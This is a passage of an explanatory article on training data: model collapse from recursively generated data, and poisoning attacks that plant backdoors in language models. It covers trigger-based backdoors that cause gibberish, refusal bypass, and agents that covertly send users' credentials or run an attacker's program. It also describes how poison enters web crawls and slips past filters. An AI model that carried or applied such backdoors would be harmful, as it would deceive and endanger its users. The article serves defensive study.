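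For language models, the clearest example of an unrepresentative sample is the shortage of text in most languages. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) tested 36 models on the same exam questions in up to 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3% between languages with plenty of text and those with little. Translation errors could account for some of the measured gap, and the present gap may be smaller because the models date from early 2025 or before. More web text would help only if people wrote it in the language concerned, because text written by other models tends to lose rare cases. Filters that remove unusual documents can also delete valid examples from groups that already have few.

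## What happens when models are trained on the output of other models?

A language model can write training text much faster than people can, and developers often train on it deliberately. They also collect it by accident, because web crawls now contain a good deal of machine-written prose. If each new model learns mainly from the previous one's output, small errors can build up over generations.

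When models are trained on the output of other models, the training process itself creates a distribution shift. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and no longer looks much like the original data.

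### How rare cases disappear

Suppose five documents in a collection of a million mention an obscure disease, and a model learns the frequency of every topic exactly. If it then writes a million documents, about five should mention the disease, but by chance the number could be three or eight. The probability that none do is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. The next model learns from this new collection alone and treats whatever number came up as the true frequency. After ten generations, there is a 42% chance that the disease has vanished. The chance is 84% for a topic that starts with a single mention and almost zero for one that starts with 100.

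A model that exactly copies the frequencies in its training data never produces a topic absent from that data, so a topic that disappears cannot return. Shumailov and colleagues show that when each model is trained on a fixed-size sample of the previous model's output, eventually only one outcome remains. The probability that a particular outcome is the one left equals its share of the original data.

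The loss can be calculated exactly for the bell curve. The first curve has variance σ². Each round draws n values from the current curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Measured from the true mean, that average would be σ² in expectation. But the sample's own mean sits in the middle of the sample, so distances from it are a little smaller. The difference is the squared gap between the two means, which is σ²/n on average. Each generation therefore gives

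expected fitted variance = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

and after t generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗσ². With n = 100, 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, so about 37% remains after 100 generations. At that variance, a value three original standard deviations from the curve's centre turns up once in 1.4 million draws instead of once in 370. The centre has also drifted, typically by about 0.8 of an original standard deviation.

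Statisticians often estimate variance by dividing by n−1 instead of n, which keeps its expected value at σ² in every generation. The variance still collapses because the changes multiply, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. The average stays at σ² only because the variance becomes very large in a few runs. In the median run with n = 100, about 36% of the original variance is left after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

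Losing most of the variance takes on the order of n generations, so with billions of examples the common patterns are safe from this effect for any realistic number of generations. For a rare topic, the relevant n is the number of examples on that topic. Real models also add other errors, because a network may be unable to represent the true distribution or training may fail to find the best fit.

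### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model predict the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned another model on these predictions. They repeated this process through the ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times.

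When models trained on no real articles after the first generation, their perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. They still did much better than the model without fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at every generation, the damage was minor.

Some of the output was worse than the averages suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a garbled account of church architecture. Given the same passage, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations wrote more text that the original model was very likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. So the models were losing rare but genuine cases while adding errors of their own.

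The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the first effect stronger because it looks for the most probable continuation and so favours typical text even before any sampling error. Penalising repetition didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

### Adding to the real data instead of replacing it

The main experiment uses the real articles for only one generation. Developers have no obvious reason to delete old data, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of replacing old data and adding to it.

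The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories with about 470 million tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so "real" data here means the data the researchers started with. Each generation of models produced a new set of the same size. Test error rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. With replacement, error rose faster when the models chose their most probable words more often, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

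The simple example of estimating a mean shows why the two cases differ. Let V be the expected squared error of an estimate from one batch of real data. Under replacement, each new batch is centred on the current estimate, and its average differs from that centre by a new random error with the same expected square, V. These expected squares add, so the expected squared error after t generations is tV.

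Now suppose the data accumulate. At generation t, the new batch makes up only 1/t of the data. It is still centred on the previous estimate, so it moves the estimate only by its own random error divided by t. The squared size of that step is V/t², and the total error is

V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same result for linear regression. They also consider an intermediate case, where the data grow at the same rate but each new set is entirely synthetic. The terms of the sum then shrink too slowly for it to stay bounded, so the error grows like the logarithm of t.

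| Generations | Replace | Synthetic only, but growing | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 V | 2.9 V | 1.55 V |
| 100 | 100 V | 5.2 V | 1.63 V |
| 1,000 | 1,000 V | 7.5 V | 1.64 V |

At generation 100, real data make up 1% of the accumulated set, but the error is only 63% higher than at the start. The language models also got worse when trained on a growing set of purely synthetic data, though more slowly than when new data replaced the old.

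Even when the error stays bounded, accumulating a lot of synthetic data gives a worse final model than using the real data alone, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes. Accumulation also worked less well for a model that generates images of faces. Its error kept rising slowly, and although the faces still varied in major features such as gender, details such as glasses seemed to disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier image experiment, on a much smaller data set, in which quality fell quickly even with accumulation.

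### Can a small synthetic share stop improvement?

A developer who collects ten times as much data usually expects a better model, and a bounded error doesn't promise that. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, claim that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. For linear regression with d features, n examples and noise variance σ², they find

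error ≈ σ²d/n + ε²c²

Here the bad data are the synthetic examples, and ε is their share of the data. The quantity c² measures how far the rule that generated the synthetic labels is from the true rule. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which is proportional to ε², like the damage near a smooth minimum of the loss.

Suppose d = 100, σ² and c² both equal 1, and 1% of the examples are synthetic. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.0001, so the synthetic data raise the error by 1%. With ten million examples, the first term falls to 0.00001 while the second stays the same, and the error is eleven times what it would be without the synthetic data. "Strong" collapse therefore refers to what happens as the data grow without limit, and the effect can be tiny on smaller datasets.

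The result holds only if the synthetic share stays above some fixed level as the data grow and the synthetic data stay wrong by a fixed amount. If the generator improves as people collect more real data, c² and the floor both fall. Giving synthetic examples less weight removes the floor only if their weight goes to zero.

The result from Dohmatob and colleagues is compatible with the accumulation result because the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit over successive generations of models, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for error that stops falling as the amount of data grows.

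The evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and imitations generated by another GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement, but the researchers only expected a plateau at larger scales. For the linear case, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) also finds an error floor when training on a mixture, but a simple two-stage procedure avoids it.

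A much larger experiment gave mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. The synthetic text included web pages that a model had rephrased and textbook chapters that a model had written from scratch.

Models trained on one third text that a model had rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with larger data budgets. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. Training on model-written textbooks alone gave clearly worse results, and for small models and data sets the best share of textbook text was often below 5%.

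Rephrased pages keep much of what a person originally wrote, while the textbooks started from little more than keywords or outlines, which may explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't quite match the theory, which assumes that real data come from the same distribution as the test data. The "real" data in this study were unfiltered web pages, and the tests used more varied and partly curated text, so rephrasing may have in effect cleaned the pages. The study covered only one generation, so it can't show whether errors build up over several.

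### Filtering the output

Developers seldom train on everything a model writes. They may run the programs it writes against tests, or have people or another model reject poor answers. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the next model trains only on synthetic examples that a verifier has accepted.

In the paper's linear regression model, the verifier has its own estimate of the true parameters and accepts examples that roughly agree with it. Without a verifier, each new estimate from training is the previous one plus noise, whereas the accepted examples pull it towards the verifier's estimate in every round.

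Using a verifier helps at first even if the verifier is somewhat wrong. Suppose the true value of a parameter is 100, the model's estimate starts at 90, the verifier is centred on 103, and each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the estimate and 103. The estimate passes 100 in the seventh round, then gets worse as it approaches 103. It still ends closer to 100 than it started, but a verifier centred on 115 would have left it further away. A stricter verifier makes the estimate approach the same value faster.

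Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits chose the best 10% of the generator's images for each digit, and the generator trained on those. The generator's score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, fell to 21.2. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly, and with weak verifiers they stopped improving early or got worse.

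The improvement came from training the verifier on additional real images, 119 times as many as the generator had started with. In another test, a small language model wrote news summaries and was trained on those closest to summaries written by people. Its scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no real improvement. Here too, the filter added information from human work that the model's own output didn't contain.

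Filtering can also speed up the loss of rare cases. Yi and colleagues suspect their image verifier rejected unusual digits more often because the generator produced worse images of them. A mistake that the verifier always accepts will persist through any number of rounds, much like a wrong answer key in reinforcement learning.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

Estimates of how much web content is AI-generated depend heavily on which pages researchers count. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about 24% of pages open to web crawlers in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used the same detector, Open Pangram, on pages from the Common Crawl archive and found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of a random sample from July 2026. Differences in sampling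 and in corrections for detector errors probably explain at least part of the gap.

AI writing is much more common on new pages. The Next Web (2026) reports that more than a third of the Pew study's pages that were published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of it. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew Research Center says make up 10% to 15% of a typical sample. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes a count of new articles by the company Graphite, in which the share written mainly by AI reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed at around half since early 2025.

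Real training looks more like accumulating data than replacing it. Developers can keep using old crawls, people still write new text, and training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. The synthetic text also comes from many models, and people have often chosen or edited it before publishing, which works as a weak filter. Models are therefore unlikely to degrade quickly into producing nonsense.

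The conditions for a limit on improvement are more plausible. The synthetic share of the web is rising, so it won't vanish as crawls grow unless developers filter it out. It is harder to say whether synthetic text will stay wrong by a fixed amount. Newer models make fewer of some errors, but they may share habits that more data won't remove. Average perplexity, like average accuracy, can hide the loss of rare cases.

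The risk is probably greatest for subjects with little older human text. A web crawl from 2020 describes medieval churches but not an event in 2026. If models write most of the pages about that event, developers need new human records of it, or a verifier with access to such records, to correct the models' mistakes.

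## What can an attacker do with a few poisoned examples?

Someone who poisons training data usually has one of three aims. A spammer who wants to make a filter useless can plant examples that raise its error rate across all mail. A fraudster may only need the filter to pass one particular message. An attacker who wants lasting access can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, the filter might work normally except that it passes any message containing a certain odd phrase.

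Damage to overall accuracy is the easiest to notice, because any test on clean data reveals it. A change to one answer barely affects test scores. The same is true of a backdoor, since testers are unlikely to type the trigger by chance.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the researchers put the trigger "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The finished model answers "Lima" to a user who suggests Quito, but agrees with the user if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor makes the model misbehave on close to 100% of prompts with the trigger, a share called the attack success rate. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger can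 stay unchanged, at about 88% for these models.

### Choosing the examples

Let D be the clean data and B a set of planted examples. The attacker's problem is to

choose B, with at most K examples, to make A(θ(B)) as large as possible,

where θ(B) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D and B together

The objective A measures the attacker's success. It could be the model's error on clean data, the probability that the model gives a chosen wrong answer to one input, or, for a backdoor, the success rate on triggered inputs minus a penalty for mistakes on ordinary ones. The attacker's problem is a two-level optimisation, because finding θ(B) for each candidate B requires the developer's whole training run.

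Nobody can search this way with a large model, but the approximation for small amounts of bad data gives a good idea of what the attacker is looking for. Planted examples with an average pull of g move the parameters by about −εH⁻¹g, where H is the curvature of the clean loss. If v is the slope of the model's score on one chosen input, that score changes by about

−ε vᵀH⁻¹g

The attacker therefore wants examples that all move this score in the same direction. Suppose each of 100 bad examples can move it by one unit. If the attacker chooses them so that they all move it the same way, the total change is 100 units. If they are random errors, equally likely to move it either way, the total change is typically about 10 units, the square root of 100. The attacker can also pick an input about which the clean data contain little evidence, so that H does little to limit how far the score moves.

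The choice of examples matters for backdoors too. According to *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), relabelled examples near the boundary between two classes cause especially large changes to the parameters. An attacker can choose examples without knowing anything about the developer's model. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), the attacker can alter a limited share of a released data set and uses a separate public network to decide which examples to alter.

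Battista Biggio and colleagues tackled the two-level problem directly in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Biggio's team moved one planted example, step by step, in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. On handwritten digits, one such example among about 100 raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

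*BadNets* (2017), by Tianyu Gu and colleagues, made backdoors in neural networks widely known. They added a trigger to some training images and changed those images' labels, which required no such search. One of their networks recognised road signs normally but mistook most stop signs with a yellow sticker for speed-limit signs.

Anyone who inspects that training set may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot because every label is correct. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Ali Shafahi and colleagues slightly altered a training image so that people still labelled it correctly, but the network represented it internally much like a chosen test image from another class. Training on the altered image then made the network misclassify the test image. One altered image could be enough if the developer retrained only the network's last layer.

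Clean-label backdoors are harder to plant. *Checkerboard* (2026) explains that the trigger has to compete with the ordinary features of the class. If a network already recognises a dog by its ears and muzzle, learning that a small pattern in the corner also means "dog" does little to reduce its training error.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining usually measured poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next. If attacks always required the same share, they would become less practical as training sets grew.

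Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 language models. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, and they trained three models with each number of documents.

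Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers had each model continue the same passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

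Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. At the standard training length, that was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but there was no sign that this protected it.

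The number of poisoned documents needed isn't exactly the same for every model size. According to Anthropic's page on the study, in the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to write gibberish about 45% of the way through training, the 7- and 13-billion models at 55% to 60%, and the 600-million model at about 75%. The poisoned documents were spread evenly, so the models had been trained on roughly 110 to 190 of them by then, which is consistent with the attack failing with 100. The smallest model also ended with the weakest backdoor, although poison made up the largest share of its data.

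In the main comparison, model size and the amount of clean text grow together. A larger model may learn more from each document, which could hide some of the effect of dilution. The extra runs on half and double the text help separate the two, because they vary the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. Attacks with the same number of poisoned documents had similar success in these runs too, but a fourfold range is much narrower than the twentyfold range in the main comparison.

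### Other behaviours and later clean training

Souly and colleagues next tried a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computing, they resumed pretraining Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved point halfway through. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

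Models learn in batches, groups of examples that together produce one update of the weights. The way the poisoned examples were spread across batches made some difference. When they made up a large part of each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that learning it takes a certain number of successive updates, so putting many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them.

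The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, using data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, the language switch needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, at all three data set sizes they tried.

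They also fitted formulas to these results. Under the formula for Llama, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success when the data set has 1,000 examples, and about 34 when it has 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so extending this one to much larger data sets would be unwise.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but the speed varied widely. Pythia's language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 updates, and how fast it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. When they put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Training on the opposite behaviour worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%,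 and a larger set nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia.

Souly and colleagues measured the 250-document gibberish backdoor in models straight from pretraining, and have not tested whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training. They also studied only a few simple behaviours, and note that more complex ones, such as harmful actions by a model that operates other software, might need more data.

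### Why a count matters for a trigger

Halder and colleagues found that a model's overall quality on clean text declines as a power law in the poisoned share of its training data. The success of the gibberish backdoor depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share, plausibly because clean text contains no evidence about the trigger, so adding more of it does not counteract the poison.

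To see how this could work, suppose a model has one weight that affects its output only when the trigger is present. Each update moves a weight by the learning rate times the average pull of the examples in the batch. Examples without the trigger have no pull on this weight. With a learning rate r and batches of b examples, K poisoned examples therefore move it during one pass through the data by about

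K × (r/b) × (average pull of a poisoned example)

The number of clean examples does not appear in this formula. It does matter for a weight that affects ordinary text, because clean examples change that weight too. If poisoned and clean examples push the weight in opposite directions, it settles where the two balance, which depends on their shares of the training data.

This also fits the earlier result that an attacker must outnumber the clean evidence on the disputed point. Clean text contains no evidence about a trigger that never occurs in it, so in principle one poisoned example could be enough for a learner that fits its data perfectly. A language model that sees each document once and makes only a small update each time needs more.

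The formula implies that a lower learning rate requires more poison. Souly and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. This increase is much smaller than the simple formula would give. In Llama, poison placed at the end of fine-tuning also had much less effect when the learning rate fell towards zero during the run.

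If the explanation is right, the share should matter again when clean text does contain evidence about the poisoned subject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) comes close to testing this. Its planted comments favoured one named entity over another, with no trigger. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity in 55.3% of cases without poison, 58.3% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. The effect grew gradually with the share and remained modest, as expected if genuine text about the same entities counteracted the poison. But with a fixed amount of training text, the number of poisoned examples rises in proportion to their share, so these figures alone can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

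Other evidence shows that this explanation is too simple. A real network has no separate weight for the trigger, and training on clean examples changes weights that the backdoor also uses. This is probably why later clean training can weaken a backdoor even when none of the clean examples contain the trigger.

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 with correct labels raised this to 60.5%, whereas adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to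 6.2%.

In the original fine-tuning data, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label 7, so the network could associate the label with either the digit or the patch. Ordinary images of these digits have no patch and aren't labeled 7, which leaves the patch as the feature that predicts the label. Clean data can therefore provide evidence about the trigger by showing how images are labeled without it.

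Poisoned examples can have a large effect on language models. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. Such lists can pass on a preference even though they contain no German words, at least between copies of the same model. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the instruction for prompts that didn't mention Michael, it gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

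They explain this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger evokes is

1 / (1 + c/K + c/(a + qM))

Here K is the number of poisoned examples, M is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data that match it except for the trigger. The constant c measures how strongly training resists a change that depends on the trigger, and a measures how strongly it resists one that depends on the task. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the result is 3% with no clean data or only unrelated clean data, and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples.

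Because of the term c/K, this model still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. Even with unlimited matching clean data, the result cannot exceed 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples, 25% for 500 and 6% for 100. In the real experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned ones. Dilution weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The regression model doesn't explain this, or why very large numbers of poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data.

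Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the two counts separately for a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models that carry out users' requests by running commands. When the date in the model's instructions reached a chosen year, the backdoored models also sent the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning this in their replies. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up almost half the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Near this threshold, four runs on the same data that differed only in their random starting points ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

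The share of poison still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Among models with a working backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones did. So clean examples help the attacker by teaching the model when to behave normally. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so the study is weaker evidence that dilution makes no difference than the pretraining runs are.

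Clarke and colleagues also cite cases in which the share of poisoned data does seem to matter. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied preference data, which developers use to train reward models, and found that poisoning less than about 5% of it failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request. The rule that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share may therefore not apply to every stage of training.

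### Harmful actions and larger models

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case in which the 250-document result did not extend to a new setting. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make an agent respond to the trigger by issuing a command to download and run the attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the finished agents did so.

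Far larger amounts of poisoned data did work. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent, after all stages of training, issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The trigger was made of rare characters.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not reported | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
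| About 500,000 (0.1% of tokens) | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The first three rows come from single runs and the last from averages of three. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion model was far less secure than either of the others, and less secure than the same size was on average with ten times as many documents. The results are too noisy to infer a scaling rule, but they don't support the idea that a few hundred documents are enough for this behaviour.

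A different trigger, a company's name in an ordinary file path, was much more effective. With 0.1% poison, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and in 50.9% of individual attempts. The smallest agent did so on 13.1% of prompts. This trigger still failed at all three model sizes with only 250 poisoned documents. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean ones.

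The attack's success depended mostly on how the researchers wrote the poison. Documents that stated the link between the trigger and the command in plain prose worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. With sample conversations and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter agent was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that sample conversations teach the model a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, whereas the prose teaches it a false fact that clean training never corrects.

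This may explain why a gibberish backdoor takes so few poisoned documents. It only has to work straight after pretraining, in the same kind of text as the poison. The agent has to produce the harmful command in a new format, after further training has taught it to answer similar requests correctly. That training doesn't include the trigger, but it does show the agent what to do in the situations where the trigger will later appear.

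The effect of model size also depends on the behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. In the propaganda study, however, larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning. The model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and the one with 1.3 billion kept under 15%.

*ToxScreen* (2026) reports tests of several backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One that made the model misclassify text worked nearly every time at 1 and 4 billion and was still strong at 70 billion, but it succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. A backdoor that stopped the model from refusing requests worked in 72% to 82% of cases at 8 and 12 billion but was weak at 4 billion and below. One that changed the sentiment of the model's answers worked at four sizes up to 12 billion but failed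 at 7 and 70 billion. Size alone therefore doesn't make a model safe, but an attacker can't assume that a backdoor that worked in one model will work in another.

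## How does bad data get into real training sets, and has it done harm?

In most poisoning experiments so far, the researchers put the bad examples into the training data themselves. Outside the laboratory, a document first has to get through a series of programs that collect, extract and filter text. These programs remove a lot of material, but they filter mostly by a document's surface features, and some introduce new errors.

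### From the web to the training set

Collecting training data for a language model usually starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers use the pages saved by Common Crawl, a public archive. A second program extracts the main text from each page's code, without menus and other clutter. Filters then remove pages that are in the wrong language, look like junk or nearly duplicate other pages. Labelling comes later, when people or models write and grade answers for fine-tuning. For image models, the caption on the web page usually serves as the label.

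A training set can get worse because some sites refuse crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, over a million customers of the network company Cloudflare had opted to block AI crawlers. If careful publishers opt out more often than careless ones, the quality of the crawled sample falls even if the remaining pages stay the same.

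Pages do change, though, and this matters most for image collections. Many of these are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the pictures would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user has to download the pictures again, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, compared a 2018 download of one such collection with their own from 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million were identical. Many of the other 1.8 million had probably just been resized or recompressed. But the captions stay fixed, so a correct caption can become wrong if a different picture appears at the same address.

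Someone could also change the pictures on purpose, because domain names lapse and new owners can put anything at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large collections for $60. In the smaller one, LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. To test whether so few could affect a model, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases.

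They also looked for signs that anyone had done this to two of the collections and found none. One suspicious address belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

As a remedy, they proposed a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the downloading program discards pictures that don't match. Six collections have adopted this. It works only if the picture was good when the maintainer listed it. It is also wasteful, since it would have kept only a third of the original pictures in the 2018 collection.

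Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which preserve any vandalism on a page when the snapshot is taken, even if editors remove it minutes later. According to Carlini and colleagues, holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

### What the filters look at

Zhang and colleagues tested filters on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. Three people checked a sample of 322 documents and found a false claim, broken logic or a misused programming function in 68%. The researchers then rebuilt the published filters of three text collections and compared how much of each kind of text got through.

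| Share of documents kept | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's filters kept false documentation far more often than real documentation. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text failed a rule against pages with too many numbers and symbols, and real documentation fails that rule even more often. In another test, the researchers changed only the format of some machine-generated nonsense pages, and the filters kept between 0% and 91.9% of them, depending on the format.

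The results for code were similar. A public filter for source code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs and 95.0% of ordinary ones. It barely reduced the share of checked programs with defects, from 66.5% to 65.2%. Such filters do remove a great deal of junk with little computation, and checking billions of documents for truth would be much harder.

Using a language model to label the errors doesn't yet solve the problem either. Six models given the same written criteria as the three human checkers agreed with them only weakly to moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the checkers' agreement with one another was 0.92. A developer who used such a model to grade training examples would still have label noise, but from a different source.

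### The odds for a planted comment

Researchers found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor, but they placed the documents directly in the training data. ExecutiveGov, a US trade publication, writes that attackers need only post that many online, which overlooks the process just described.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much the process stops. The researchers considered comments that strangers leave on other people's web pages, and asked how likely it is that a page picked at random from Common Crawl carries such a comment into a finished training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

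3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

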